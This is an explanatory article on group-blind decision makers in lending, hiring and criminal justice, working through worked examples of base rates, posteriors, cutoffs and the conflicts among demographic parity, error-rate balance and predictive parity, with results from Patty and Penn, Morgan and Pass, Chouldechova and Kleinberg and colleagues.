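# Group-blind decision makers: does ignoring group membership in the payoff make decisions fair?

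## What a group-blind decision maker is and what could count as fair

A group-blind decision maker is a person, an organisation or an algorithm that values an outcome the same regardless of the protected group of the person it judges. A protected group is a race, a sex, a religion or another category on which law or custom forbids discrimination. For example, suppose a loan officer cares only about repayment. A loan repaid with interest is worth the same to her whether the borrower belongs to group X or group Y, and a default costs her the same. An employer who wants only competent staff is also group-blind.

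Such an officer has no wish to favour either group, but she may still treat an applicant's group as evidence about repayment, and she may be right that it is. Even if she never learns anyone's group, one group can still end up with far fewer loans than the other. Whether either of these things is unfair depends on what fairness requires, and there are several serious but conflicting answers to that question.

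### Payoff, information and outcome

People use the word "blind" for three different things, none of which implies the others. The decision maker's payoff, meaning the value she attaches to each combination of what she does and what the person turns out to be like, may not depend on group membership. The information she has when she decides may not include group membership. Or group membership may make no difference to the outcome, so that both groups get loans or jobs at the same rate.

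Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, describe an employer who gains 1 from hiring a qualified worker, loses 2 from hiring an unqualified one and gets 0 from hiring nobody. These payoffs are the same for men and women. In their example, half the men and half the women are qualified, and the employer sees each applicant's sex and test result. Four in five of the men who do well on the test are qualified, but only three in five of the women who do well are, because the test is less accurate for women. The employer expects to gain from hiring an applicant only when the chance that the applicant is qualified is more than two in three. The employer therefore hires every man who does well and no women, not even qualified ones, despite having nothing against women.

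Missing information can prevent a decision maker from discriminating even when he wants to. Suppose a bank manager dislikes members of group Y and would give up some profit to avoid dealing with them. Head office sends him files that contain income and payment history but no name, address or photograph. If nothing in the files reveals group membership, he cannot act on his dislike, even though his payoff is not group-blind. Approval rates may still differ between groups because incomes may differ. Chicago's traffic cameras are a real example of unequal outcomes without information about group membership. There is little reason to think that the cameras distinguish drivers by race, but the news organisation ProPublica found that in 2020 households in majority-Black ZIP codes got tickets at more than three times the rate of households in majority-white ones. Patty and Penn think the gap is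 at least arguably due to differences in speed limits and driving conditions across the city.

Now suppose head office gives the same manager complete files and orders him to approve 40% of the applicants from each group. The outcome is equal, but he has to look at each applicant's group to fill the quotas, and he still dislikes group Y. He may not bother to pick the Y applicants who are most likely to repay.

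### The evidence and its errors

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 50 of the X applicants and 20 of the Y applicants would repay it. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates, which some authors call "prevalence". The officer cannot see who would repay, so she uses a signal, which is imperfect evidence such as a test result, a score or another system's recommendation. Here the signal is a credit check that comes back either good or bad.

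Measurement noise is the degree to which signals depart from the truth. Suppose the credit check comes back good for 80% of the people who would repay and bad for 80% of those who would not, in both groups. If both figures were 100%, there would be no noise, and if both were 50%, the check would give the officer no information about who would repay. Noise can differ between groups even when base rates do not. In the hiring example above, the test gives the right answer for 80% of men and 60% of women.

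A signal and a base rate together give a posterior probability, the probability that a person is qualified (here, that she would repay) given the signal and anything else the officer knows. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, and it is easiest with head counts. Of the 20 Y applicants who would repay, 16 get a good report. Of the 80 who would not, 16 get a good report as well, because the check is wrong about a fifth of them. That makes 32 good reports, half of them correct:

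P(repays | good report, group Y) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%.

For an X applicant with the same report, the posterior is 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. An officer who does not know the applicant's group has to use the pooled figures, 56 correct reports out of 82, which give about 68%. The same report therefore leads to three different posteriors, depending on what the officer knows about the applicant's group.

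An officer with a group-blind payoff compares the posterior with a cutoff, the probability above which approving someone is better for her than rejecting them. The cutoff depends on how much she gains from a good loan and loses on a bad one.

Many lenders and courts use a numerical score instead of a good or bad report. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual condition for reading such a score as a probability: in every group, a share s of the people with score s must turn out to have the quality in question. A score that meets this condition is calibrated. For example, if a calibrated score predicts repayment, 70% of the X applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, and so do 70% of the Y applicants. The credit check's "good" cannot be treated as a calibrated score, because 80% of the applicants rated "good" repay in one group and 50% in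 the other.

### Three standards on one table

Suppose the officer approves everyone with a good report. This rule may not maximize her payoff, but it gives a table of counts that we can use to check all the common standards of fairness.

| | X, approved | X, refused | Y, approved | Y, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Would default | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 32 | 68 |

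A false positive is a person whom the officer approves but who would default. There are 10 in group X and 16 in group Y. A false negative is a person whom she refuses but who would have repaid. There are 10 in X and 4 in Y. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people in the group who would default (10 of 50 in X, 16 of 80 in Y). The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number who would repay (10 of 50 in X, 4 of 20 in Y). Papers differ in the denominator they use. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023), for instance, defines the "false positive rate" as false positives divided by everyone in the group, which here would give 10% in X and 16% in Y instead of 20% in both.

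**Equal selection rates**, or demographic parity, requires the officer to approve the same share of each group. She approves 50% of X and 32% of Y, so she doesn't meet this standard. One practical advantage is that anyone can check it without knowing who would have repaid. One weakness is that approving applicants by lottery would also meet the standard. US law has a related concept, disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. In some fields, such a practice is unlawful unless the institution can justify it.

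**Error-rate balance**, or equalized odds, requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Both rates are 20% in both groups, so the officer meets this standard. From the applicant's point of view, this means that someone who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan whichever group she belongs to, and someone who would default has a 20% chance. Patty and Penn therefore interpret error-rate balance as fairness to individuals, and they add that it gives members of both groups the same incentive to become people who repay.

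**Predictive parity** requires that the same decision imply the same probability of being qualified in every group. The officer violates it in both her approvals and her refusals. Of the people she approves, 80% of the X borrowers repay, compared with 50% of the Y borrowers. Of those she refuses, 80% of the X applicants would have defaulted, compared with 94% of the Y applicants. This standard suits someone who sees the decision afterwards and has to rely on it. A colleague who takes over the officer's loan book would still have a reason to ask which group each borrower belongs to, because approval implies a different probability of repayment in each group.

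So an unprejudiced officer's decisions can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail two others. Changing the numbers would not generally remove the conflict, because when base rates differ and the evidence is imperfect, no rule can meet both error-rate balance and predictive parity except in a few special cases.

The best-known public dispute over these standards concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, 44.85% of African-American defendants had received a high-risk score, compared with 23.45% of white defendants (figures cited in Morgan and Pass, 2017, *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*). Northpointe, the company that sold the tool, appealed to predictive parity, replying that Black and white defendants with a high-risk score were equally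 likely to be truly high risk. Both claims could be true of the same data. Comparing error rates across fields also requires keeping track of whom each error harms. A "positive" in COMPAS is a high-risk label, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in lending a false positive is a loan to someone who should not have received one.

### Where the idea came from

Economists first studied discrimination as a matter of preferences. In Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), a person has a "taste for discrimination" if, as the encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* puts it, he would pay to keep a social or psychological distance from members of some group. Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015) explains how an employer literally pays. If prejudice has pushed down the wages of Black workers, an employer who refuses to hire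 them has to spend more on equally productive white workers. In Becker's theory, the worker's group enters the employer's payoff directly. This is taste-based discrimination, unequal treatment because the decision maker values one group's members less, and a group-blind payoff rules it out by definition.

In the early 1970s Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow took the taste away and found that unequal treatment could remain. Their subject was statistical discrimination, in which a decision maker uses group membership as evidence about the individual. Economists often cite the two together, but Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, point out that they proposed different sources of inequality. Phelps's employer, in 1972, sees a noisy signal of each worker's skill and knows the average skill of each group. The best estimate of a worker's skill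 is then a weighted average:

expected skill = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average,

where w is the variance of skill within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, w is one half. A worker with a signal of 80 from a group that averages 60 gets an estimate of 70, and a worker with the same signal from a group that averages 50 gets 65. Phelps also considered groups with the same average skill but different amounts of noise, which changes w and again makes two workers with the same signal look different to the employer.

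Arrow's theory does not require the groups to differ at first. If employers believe that few members of a group have acquired a skill, they will be slow to give its members skilled jobs. The members will then have little reason to acquire the skill, and the belief will come true. Arrow presented the theory at a Princeton conference in 1971, and Ashenfelter and Rees collected the papers in *Discrimination in labor markets*.

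None of this requires ill will, and a group-blind payoff does nothing to prevent it. Patty and Penn remark that statistical discrimination can be just as harmful as prejudice to the people it affects.

Computer scientists came to blindness differently, because their models mostly had no employer with preferences, only a program and a list of inputs. The natural first idea was to remove the group from the list. This is called "fairness through unawareness", and *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) still lists it as a basic definition, under which an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) credits the definition to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, while *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) credits Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who in 2018 offered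 it only as a baseline.

Few now defend ignoring group membership as sufficient for fairness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of a résumé that omits gender and ethnicity but includes the applicant's location, a proxy that may still reveal much of what the employer left out. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that leaving out group membership sometimes deprives a model of useful information. Both objections are about the decision maker's information rather than its goals.

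In 2017, Morgan and Pass modeled a decision maker's preferences and information together. Their decision maker, a judge for example, sees a defendant's group and the output of a classifier (a program that sorts people into categories), and receives a payoff that depends only on the defendant's true class and the action taken. This payoff is group-blind, though they don't use that term. They reserve the word "fair" for a judge who ignores the group when deciding, so in their terms an unprejudiced judge may still have to discriminate because of the evidence.

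The name itself, in the sense that matters here, comes from an appendix to Patty and Penn's working paper of 2023. They imagine a reviewer who looks at an algorithm's decision about a person and then chooses what happens to that person; a loan officer with an automated recommendation in front of her is their first example. The reviewer's payoff u can depend on the consequence x she chooses, the person's actual behaviour β, the algorithm's decision d and the person's group g. It is group blind if

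u(x, β, d, g) = u(x, β, d, g′)

for every x, β and d and for any two groups g and g′. Change the group, hold everything else fixed, and the payoff stays put. The definition places no limit on what the reviewer knows or on how many people from each group she approves. Patty and Penn treat it as a starting condition, on the ground that there is little reason to expect equal treatment from a reviewer whose payoff lacks the property.

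### Other uses of "group-blind"

Most authors use "group-blind" to describe a decision rule, not the decision maker's payoff. Canetti and colleagues call a classifier group blind if its output does not depend on the group it receives as an input. Patty and Penn themselves used the phrase that way in their 2022 article, when they warned that a "group-blind" decision rule may be a poor idea if the data on one group are noisier.

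Even when "group-blind" describes a rule, the term can mislead, because a rule that isn't given a person's group can still use an estimate of it. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) studies which classifier is most accurate without receiving the group, subject to a limit on how unequally it treats qualified people from different groups. The best one estimates each person's group from the other features and adjusts the threshold to match.

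Economists also use the term "color-blind", which Fang and Moro apply to outcomes in which two groups end up behaving identically. "Fairness under unawareness" is even more confusing because it has two meanings. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* uses it as the heading for a passage on rules that leave demographics out. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris, 2025) uses it for cases where an auditor wants to measure fairness but doesn't have the group labels.

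From here on, "group-blind" describes only payoffs. A payoff is group-blind if it is the same for two people who differ only in group membership. A decision rule is group-unaware if it does not take group membership as an input, regardless of what its designer wants or what can be inferred from its inputs. Outcomes are equal or unequal by a stated standard, such as selection rates, error rates or predictive parity.

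## Deriving the decisions a group-blind payoff leads to

Patty and Penn define a group-blind payoff in a model of someone who reviews an algorithm's decisions. They built the model around the question of whether this reviewer would want to know which group each individual comes from. If she would, the same decision means different things in different groups, and she may treat the groups differently even if she has nothing against either.

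### The reviewer's problem

A person's behaviour β equals 1 if the person has the quality in question and 0 if not. The algorithm receives a signal of β rather than β itself, and bases its decision d on that signal and possibly on the person's group g. The reviewer sees d and g, then chooses the consequence x. The reviewer could be a judge who sets bail after reading a defendant's risk score, or an employer who receives a hiring program's recommendation.

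Patty and Penn assume that the reviewer knows each group's base rate and measurement noise, and how the algorithm reaches its decisions. A real reviewer who was mistaken about group Y's base rate would follow the same reasoning to the wrong answer, even though her payoff would still be group-blind. Patty and Penn also treat the base rates as fixed. Coate and Loury study what happens when they aren't in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, which looks at how employers' beliefs about workers and the workers' productivity determine each other.

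For each consequence x that she could choose, the reviewer's expected payoff is

P(β = 1 | d, g) × u(x, 1, d, g) + P(β = 0 | d, g) × u(x, 0, d, g),

and she picks the x that makes this largest. The group g enters twice, through the probabilities and through the payoff u. If her payoff is group-blind, g drops out of u, but it stays in the probabilities, and that is enough to produce everything in the rest of this section.

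### From payoffs to a cutoff

Suppose the reviewer can only approve or reject. Approving a qualified person gains her b, approving an unqualified one loses her c, and rejecting anybody gives 0. If p is the posterior probability that the person is qualified, approving is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average. This is at least 0 when

p ≥ c / (b + c).

With b = 2 and c = 3, the cutoff is 3/5, or 0.6. At that probability, five approvals lead on average to three good outcomes, which gain her 6 in total, and two bad ones, which lose her 6, so she breaks even.

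Rejections may have costs and benefits too, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the cutoff for this general case. If a decision maker gains b′ by rejecting an unqualified person and loses c′ by rejecting a qualified one, the cutoff becomes (b′ + c) / (b + b′ + c + c′). For example, a lender who loses 1 whenever a good customer goes to a rival should lower her cutoff from 0.6 to 3/6, or 0.5. The paper also applies the formula to a judge who detains defendants to prevent crime. Her cutoff is the cost of detaining someone divided by the value of preventing a crime, so if a crime is twice as bad as a detention, she should detain anyone who is at least 50% likely to commit one.

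None of these quantities depends on the group, so the cutoff is the same for X and Y. By contrast, a reviewer who dislikes dealing with group Y, and so loses 0.5 from her payoff each time she approves one of its members, has a cutoff of 0.6 for X and (3 + 0.5)/5, or 0.7, for Y. A group-blind payoff rules out this gap, which is why Corbett-Davies and Goel regard a single, properly chosen cutoff as free of taste-based discrimination. But a shared cutoff doesn't prove that the payoff is group-blind. Someone who cared twice as much about X's loans as about Y's, good and bad alike, would have b = 4 and c = 6 for X and would still use a cutoff of 0.6 for everyone.

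Patty and Penn's definition also lets the payoff depend on the algorithm's decision. Suppose the reviewer has to write a justification whenever she departs from the recommendation, which lowers her payoff by 1. Refusing a recommended applicant now gives her −1 instead of 0, so she approves recommended applicants at any posterior above 0.4. Approving someone against the recommendation gives her 1 less than before, so she does that only when the posterior is at least 0.8. Both cutoffs are the same for X and Y, and her payoff is still group-blind.

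Corbett-Davies and Goel list several conditions under which a single cutoff may not be the best policy: the costs may vary from person to person, the decision maker may dislike risk, she may lack the capacity to approve everyone who clears the cutoff, or the value of one approval may depend on who else gets approved. A capacity limit changes the policy least. A reviewer with money for only 20 loans gives them to the applicants with the highest posteriors, and still uses group membership only as evidence. The last condition matters more because it can make the payoff itself depend on group membership. For example, a college that values a diverse class gains more from admitting a student when it has few others from the same group, so its payoff is not group-blind.

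### The running example with the group in view

This example again uses 100 applicants from each group, with base rates of 50% in X and 20% in Y and a credit check that is right 80% of the time in both. The algorithm recommends everyone with a good report (a positive signal) and nobody else. The reviewer sees each applicant's group and has b = 2 and c = 3.

| Applicants | Number | Qualified | Posterior | Payoff from approving one | She |
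|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, positive | 50 | 40 | 80% | +1.0 | approves |
| X, negative | 50 | 10 | 20% | −2.0 | rejects |
| Y, positive | 32 | 16 | 50% | −0.5 | rejects |
| Y, negative | 68 | 4 | 6% | −2.7 | rejects |

The lender approves half of group X and nobody from group Y. She rejects sixteen Y applicants who would have repaid and whose reports correctly showed it. If she could not see group membership, the pooled posterior of 68% would clear the cutoff and all sixteen would get loans. She rejects them because approving a Y applicant with a good report would lose her 0.5 on average, not because she wants to exclude them.

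This result holds for any cutoff between 0.5 and 0.8, which with b = 2 means any loss c between 2 and 8. Between 0.2 and 0.5, she approves the positives from both groups and looks even-handed. Between 0.06 and 0.2, she approves everyone from X but only the positives from Y, and above 0.8 she approves nobody. Two lenders with group-blind payoffs can therefore treat group Y very differently just because one of them loses more on a default.

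*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) works out the best rule for a judge deciding whom to detain, with and without fairness requirements. Each detention adds p − c to the paper's measure of public benefit, where p is the probability that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released and c is the cost of detention, measured in crimes prevented. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule is to detain exactly those defendants with p of at least c, whatever their race. If the judge must detain equal shares of each group, or must have equal false positive rates across groups, the best rule generally uses a different cutoff for each group. For instance, she might detain Black defendants whose risk is at least 20% and white defendants whose risk is at least 10%.

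The same thing happens to the reviewer. With no constraint, she earns 50, which is 1 for each of the 50 X applicants she approves. If she must balance error rates, her best option is to follow the algorithm, and the 32 approvals from Y reduce her total to 34. If she must approve equal shares, her best option is to approve 32 from each group, all with good reports, for a total of 16. She then turns away 18 X applicants who are each 80% likely to repay while approving Y applicants who are 50% likely to. People who want a single standard for individuals will object to that, people who want equal results for groups will object to her unconstrained choice, and her payoff doesn't determine who is right.

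### When the reviewer has no use for the group

Patty and Penn name two ways the group might stop mattering. An algorithm satisfies "equal consequences" if, for each decision it can issue, the reviewer has a best response that is the same for both groups. It is "prejudice-free" if she expects the same payoff whichever group the person she is reviewing comes from. The term does not refer to anyone's attitudes.

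In the body of their paper, they define prejudice freeness from the perspective of the person being judged. It holds if, once the algorithm has decided, nobody would gain from belonging to the other group. (Envy freeness, a companion idea, is the same condition applied before the decision.) The running example is not prejudice free. A Y applicant with a good report would do better as a member of X, because the reviewer would take the same report to mean an 80% chance of repayment instead of 50%.

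Patty and Penn state in Proposition 4 that, for a reviewer with a group-blind payoff, an algorithm is prejudice-free exactly when it satisfies equal consequences. They add that both properties are equivalent to predictive parity if there are only two behaviours, such as repaying and defaulting.

One direction follows easily from predictive parity, under which a given decision implies the same posterior in both groups. The payoff is also the same in both groups, so every consequence has the same expected payoff for an X applicant as for a Y applicant with the same decision. The best consequence and its expected payoff to the reviewer are therefore the same for both. This argument doesn't need a cutoff, so it also applies to a judge choosing among many bail amounts.

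Parity may be impossible. In the running example, no algorithm that relies on this credit check can achieve it while using both decisions in both groups. Even Y applicants with good reports are only 50% likely to be qualified, so at most 50% of the Y applicants who get any given decision can be qualified. Parity would impose the same limit on X. Since half of all X applicants are qualified, exactly 50% of those who get each decision would have to be qualified. Parity would then require the same in Y, which is impossible because only 20% of Y applicants are qualified overall.

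### Where the converse fails

If group Y's base rate rises from 20% to about 32% and nothing else changes, a Y applicant with a positive signal has a 65% chance of being qualified, and one with a negative signal has about a 10% chance. The figures for X are still 80% and 20%. In both groups, the chance is above the 60% cutoff after a positive signal and below it after a negative one, so the reviewer approves everyone the algorithm recommends and rejects everyone else. Equal consequences holds, but predictive parity does not, because recommended applicants are more likely to be qualified in X (80%) than in Y (65%).

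The algorithm isn't prejudice-free either. The reviewer earns 1.0 on average from approving a recommended X applicant but only 0.25 from approving a recommended Y applicant, so she would rather review X applicants even though she treats recommended applicants from both groups identically.

Like equal consequences, prejudice freeness doesn't guarantee parity. If the base rates are the original ones and a default costs her 10, the cutoff rises to 10/12, or about 0.83, and she rejects everyone. She gets 0 from each applicant in either group, so the algorithm counts as prejudice-free, but a good report still means an 80% chance of repayment in one group and 50% in the other.

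Even the link between prejudice freeness and equal consequences can fail, although only in a stranger case. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the algorithm reports the signal correctly for X but reverses it for Y. The reviewer gains 1 for each correct approval or rejection. A recommended applicant has an 80% chance of being qualified in X but only 20% in Y, so she approves the X applicant and rejects the Y applicant. She is 80% likely to be right in both cases, so her expected payoff is the same for both groups, even though her decisions about recommended applicants depend entirely on their group.

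The proof of Proposition 4 goes wrong when Patty and Penn rescale the reviewer's payoff. They subtract u(x, 0, d, g) from her payoff for each consequence x, so that she gets 0 from an unqualified person whatever she does. Subtracting the same number from every option would not change which one is best, but the number here is −3 for approving and 0 for rejecting. After the subtraction, approving a qualified person gives her 5 and approving an unqualified one gives her 0, so she would approve anyone with any chance of being qualified. Patty and Penn then set the remaining payoff to 1 for every consequence, which makes her payoff equal to the posterior probability. Equal payoffs now do mean equal posteriors, but her payoff no longer depends on her decision.

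A similar theorem in the body of the paper avoids the problem because it assumes that the payoff after a decision is proportional to the posterior. Under that assumption, prejudice freeness and predictive parity are equivalent if and only if the constant of proportionality is the same in both groups. (Confusingly, Patty and Penn call this condition on the constants "equal consequences" too.) The proportionality assumption is sometimes realistic. If a lender sets an interest rate that moves with every point of risk, any difference in posteriors changes the borrower's rate, so identical treatment requires parity. With a yes-or-no decision, people with very different posteriors can be treated identically because both posteriors fall on the same side of the cutoff.

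### One cutoff or every cutoff

The converse holds if equal consequences is required for every b and c, not only for one reviewer's. Posteriors of 80% and 65% lead to the same treatment at a cutoff of 0.6, but a reviewer with a cutoff of 0.7 would approve X's positives and reject Y's. Whenever two posteriors differ, some cutoff lies between them, so the stronger requirement forces the posteriors to be equal, and predictive parity follows. This requirement makes sense for a credit score that a company sells to hundreds of lenders with different margins, but it is excessive for a tool that one office uses with one known cutoff.

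*Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018) finds the same difference in a model of college admissions and hiring. The model has two groups of students with different distributions of ability. A college admits students based on a noisy exam and then gives them noisy grades. An employer sees each graduate's grade and group, knows the admissions rule, and hires anyone whose expected ability is at least C, the cost of hiring. The employer's payoff from a hire is the graduate's ability minus C, so it is group-blind.

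If the college requires the same exam score from everyone, the employer will treat graduates from different groups differently. For example, a Bayesian employer requires higher grades from a group with lower average ability. A college that knows C can prevent this by setting a different exam threshold for each group, so that expected ability reaches C at the same grade in both. The employer can then ignore group membership, but only because the college used it to set the thresholds.

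This stops working if C could be anywhere in an interval, perhaps because there are several employers. Expected ability would then have to match across groups over a range of grades. Kannan and colleagues prove that this requires admitted students in each group to have the same distribution of ability, and that no pair of exam thresholds can make the distributions equal when the groups start out different.

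An exception is a very selective college that sets one high exam threshold for everyone and publishes no grades. Average ability among graduates may still differ between the groups, but both averages are above every C in the interval. No employer's cutoff falls between them, so employers hire every graduate. When grades vary continuously, some students always end up close to some employer's cutoff, where the difference between groups decides who gets hired.

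### How a rational user undoes a fair classifier

In the running example, the algorithm itself satisfies error-rate balance because it follows the credit check. But after the reviewer's decisions, a qualified X applicant still has an 80% chance of a loan, while a qualified Y applicant has no chance. An auditor who tested only the algorithm would have missed this disparity.

Morgan and Pass prove that the problem is general. In their terms, a classifier has "rational fairness" if no user with a group-blind payoff can gain by looking at the group as well as at the classifier's output. The definition covers every such payoff and every finite set of actions, so it includes the stronger requirement from the previous subsection. Their main result is that, when people fall into two classes, a classifier can have both error-rate balance and rational fairness only if the groups have the same base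 rates or the evidence separates the two classes perfectly. Otherwise, if the classifier has error-rate balance, some user with a group-blind payoff will gain by treating the groups differently.

Bayes' rule in terms of odds gives the reason:

odds after a recommendation = base odds × (share of the qualified recommended / share of the unqualified recommended).

Error-rate balance makes the last factor the same in both groups, here 80/20, or 4. The base odds are 1 to 1 in X and 1 to 4 in Y, so the odds after a recommendation are 4 to 1 in X and 1 to 1 in Y. The odds in X are four times those in Y both before and after the recommendation. Error-rate balance makes the classifier fair by one standard, but it also preserves this difference, which the user then acts on.

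Morgan and Pass's result also covers classifiers that meet each standard only approximately. Suppose the classifier's rates for qualified people, and for unqualified people, each differ between groups by a factor of at most about 1.1, and no user can gain more than about 2% by considering group membership. If the evidence is imperfect, the groups' base rates can then differ by a factor of at most about 1.5. In the running example they differ by a factor of 2.5, so no classifier could meet both conditions.

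Morgan and Pass construct a simple game to show that a gap in posteriors always gives some user a reason to discriminate. The user can play "Risky", which pays 1 if the person is qualified and 0 otherwise, or "Safe", which pays a fixed amount between the two groups' posteriors. With posteriors of 0.8 for group X and 0.5 for group Y, the safe payment would be about 0.63. A user who sees the group plays Risky on X and Safe on Y. A user who ignores it and always plays the same action loses about 21% of the best available payoff in one group or the other. Tossing a coin between the two actions is the best way to ignore the group, because it limits the loss to about 10.5% in each.

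Morgan and Pass prove that predictive parity implies rational fairness, and they are more careful than Patty and Penn about the converse. They state that the two are not equivalent in general, and they prove that rational fairness implies predictive parity only for classifiers whose error rates are not too far apart. This condition ensures that every output occurs in both groups. Without it, a classifier could name the group in its output, as in "X, positive" or "Y, positive", and a user who read only the output could still discriminate without consulting group membership separately.

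The result guarantees only that some group-blind user will treat the groups differently. A lender with a cutoff of 0.4 would follow the algorithm's advice for both groups. So would the reviewer who loses 1 by departing from it, since the Y positives, at 50%, are above her lower cutoff. Error rates also stay balanced if the user bases her decision on the output alone. An institution that buys a classifier because of its balanced error rates therefore needs to know who will use it, what else they will see and how much they will lose from their mistakes.

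All of this assumes that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows that when people respond to incentives, a designer can achieve both error-rate balance and predictive parity by adjusting rewards and penalties until both groups behave alike. This may require giving the same decision different consequences in different groups.

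## Working out what different base rates do under one cutoff

In the running example, the reviewer had a reason to look at group membership because a good report meant an 80% chance of repayment in X and only 50% in Y. A calibrated score removes that reason, because a given score implies the same chance of repayment in both groups. This is the most favourable case for blindness, because her payoff is group-blind and she can use a group-unaware rule without lowering it. If base rates differ, though, the two groups still fare differently.

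### Three scores and one cutoff

Suppose 200 people apply from each group, and the score takes three values.

| Score | X applicants | Qualified | Y applicants | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| All | 200 | 115 | 200 | 85 |

The base rates are 57.5% in X and 42.5% in Y. The reviewer still gains 2 from a good approval and loses 3 on a bad one, so her cutoff is 0.6. She approves everyone who scores 0.8, which is 50% of X and 25% of Y. In both groups, 80% of the people she approves are qualified.

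Her error rates differ much more between the groups. She approves 80 of the 115 qualified people in X, a true positive rate of 70%, and 40 of the 85 in Y, a rate of 47%. She also approves 20 of the 85 unqualified people in X, a false positive rate of 24%, and 10 of the 115 in Y, a rate of 9%.

The first difference hurts qualified Y applicants, who have less than an even chance of approval. They get low scores more often because they look, on paper, like people who mostly would not repay, not because they are less able to repay themselves. The second difference helps unqualified X applicants if approval is a benefit whatever happens next, as a job usually is. A loan is a less clear case, since a borrower who defaults can lose her savings and damage her credit record. Both differences therefore tend to favour the group with the higher base rate when approval is good for people, but they work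 against that group when a "positive" is a punishment.

Even predictive parity holds only in part. Among the applicants she refuses, 35% of those from X are qualified, compared with 30% of those from Y. The rates are equal among approved applicants only because there is just one score above the cutoff. If she lowered the cutoff to 0.4, she would also approve applicants who score 0.5, and 70% of the approved X applicants would be qualified, compared with 65% of the approved Y applicants. Canetti and colleagues prove that a single cutoff on a calibrated score cannot in general guarantee equal predictive values, because turning scores into decisions loses different information in each group.

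### Chouldechova's identity

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that these differences follow from a short calculation. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of approved people who are qualified, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates.

The reviewer approves pN × (1 − FNR) qualified people. Among those she approves, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so she also approves pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of unqualified people in the group, gives

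FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This holds for any rule that approves somebody. If PPV is the same in both groups, the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate must be proportional to the base odds, p/(1 − p). The base odds are 1.35 in X and 0.74 in Y, so this ratio is 1.83 times as high in X. The reviewer can choose which error rate differs, but she can't avoid a difference. She could bring X's false positive rate down to Y's 9% by approving only 37 of the 100 X applicants who score 0.8, but X's true positive rate would then fall from 70% to 26%.

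*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) runs the same calculation for groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and finds that their error rates differ at every threshold.

One exception is equal base rates. The other is usually given as perfect prediction, but the identity requires slightly less. If the reviewer never approves an unqualified person, PPV is 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups, and the identity holds whatever the base rates are, even if she misses 30% of the qualified people in each group. Perfect prediction is necessary only when refused people must also be equally likely to be qualified in both groups, which is part of predictive parity as defined earlier.

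Equal selection rates conflict with error-rate balance for a similar reason, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) explains. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. If X and Y have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). In the earlier credit-check example, the difference was 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points (50% versus 32%). The difference disappears only if base rates are equal or the reviewer approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would.

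### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a lender can't avoid the problem by using the scores directly, for example to set interest rates, instead of drawing a cutoff. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. The second and third adapt error-rate balance to scores. The three-score example meets only the first. Qualified people average 0.68 in X and 0.57 in Y, and unqualified people average 0.43 in X and 0.32 in Y.

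The proof takes a few lines. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Suppose qualified people average m₁ in both groups and unqualified people average m₀. Then

p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p

in each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves (m₁ − m₀) multiplied by the gap in base rates on one side, and the gap itself on the other. If the gap is not zero, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0. All three conditions can therefore hold only with equal base rates or perfect prediction.

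When base rates are equal, the conditions can all hold together, but a given score or cutoff may still violate them. Suppose half of each group is qualified and scores are calibrated in both groups. Everyone in the first group scores 0.5, while the second group splits evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. A decision maker who uses a cutoff of 0.6 approves half of the second group and nobody from the first.

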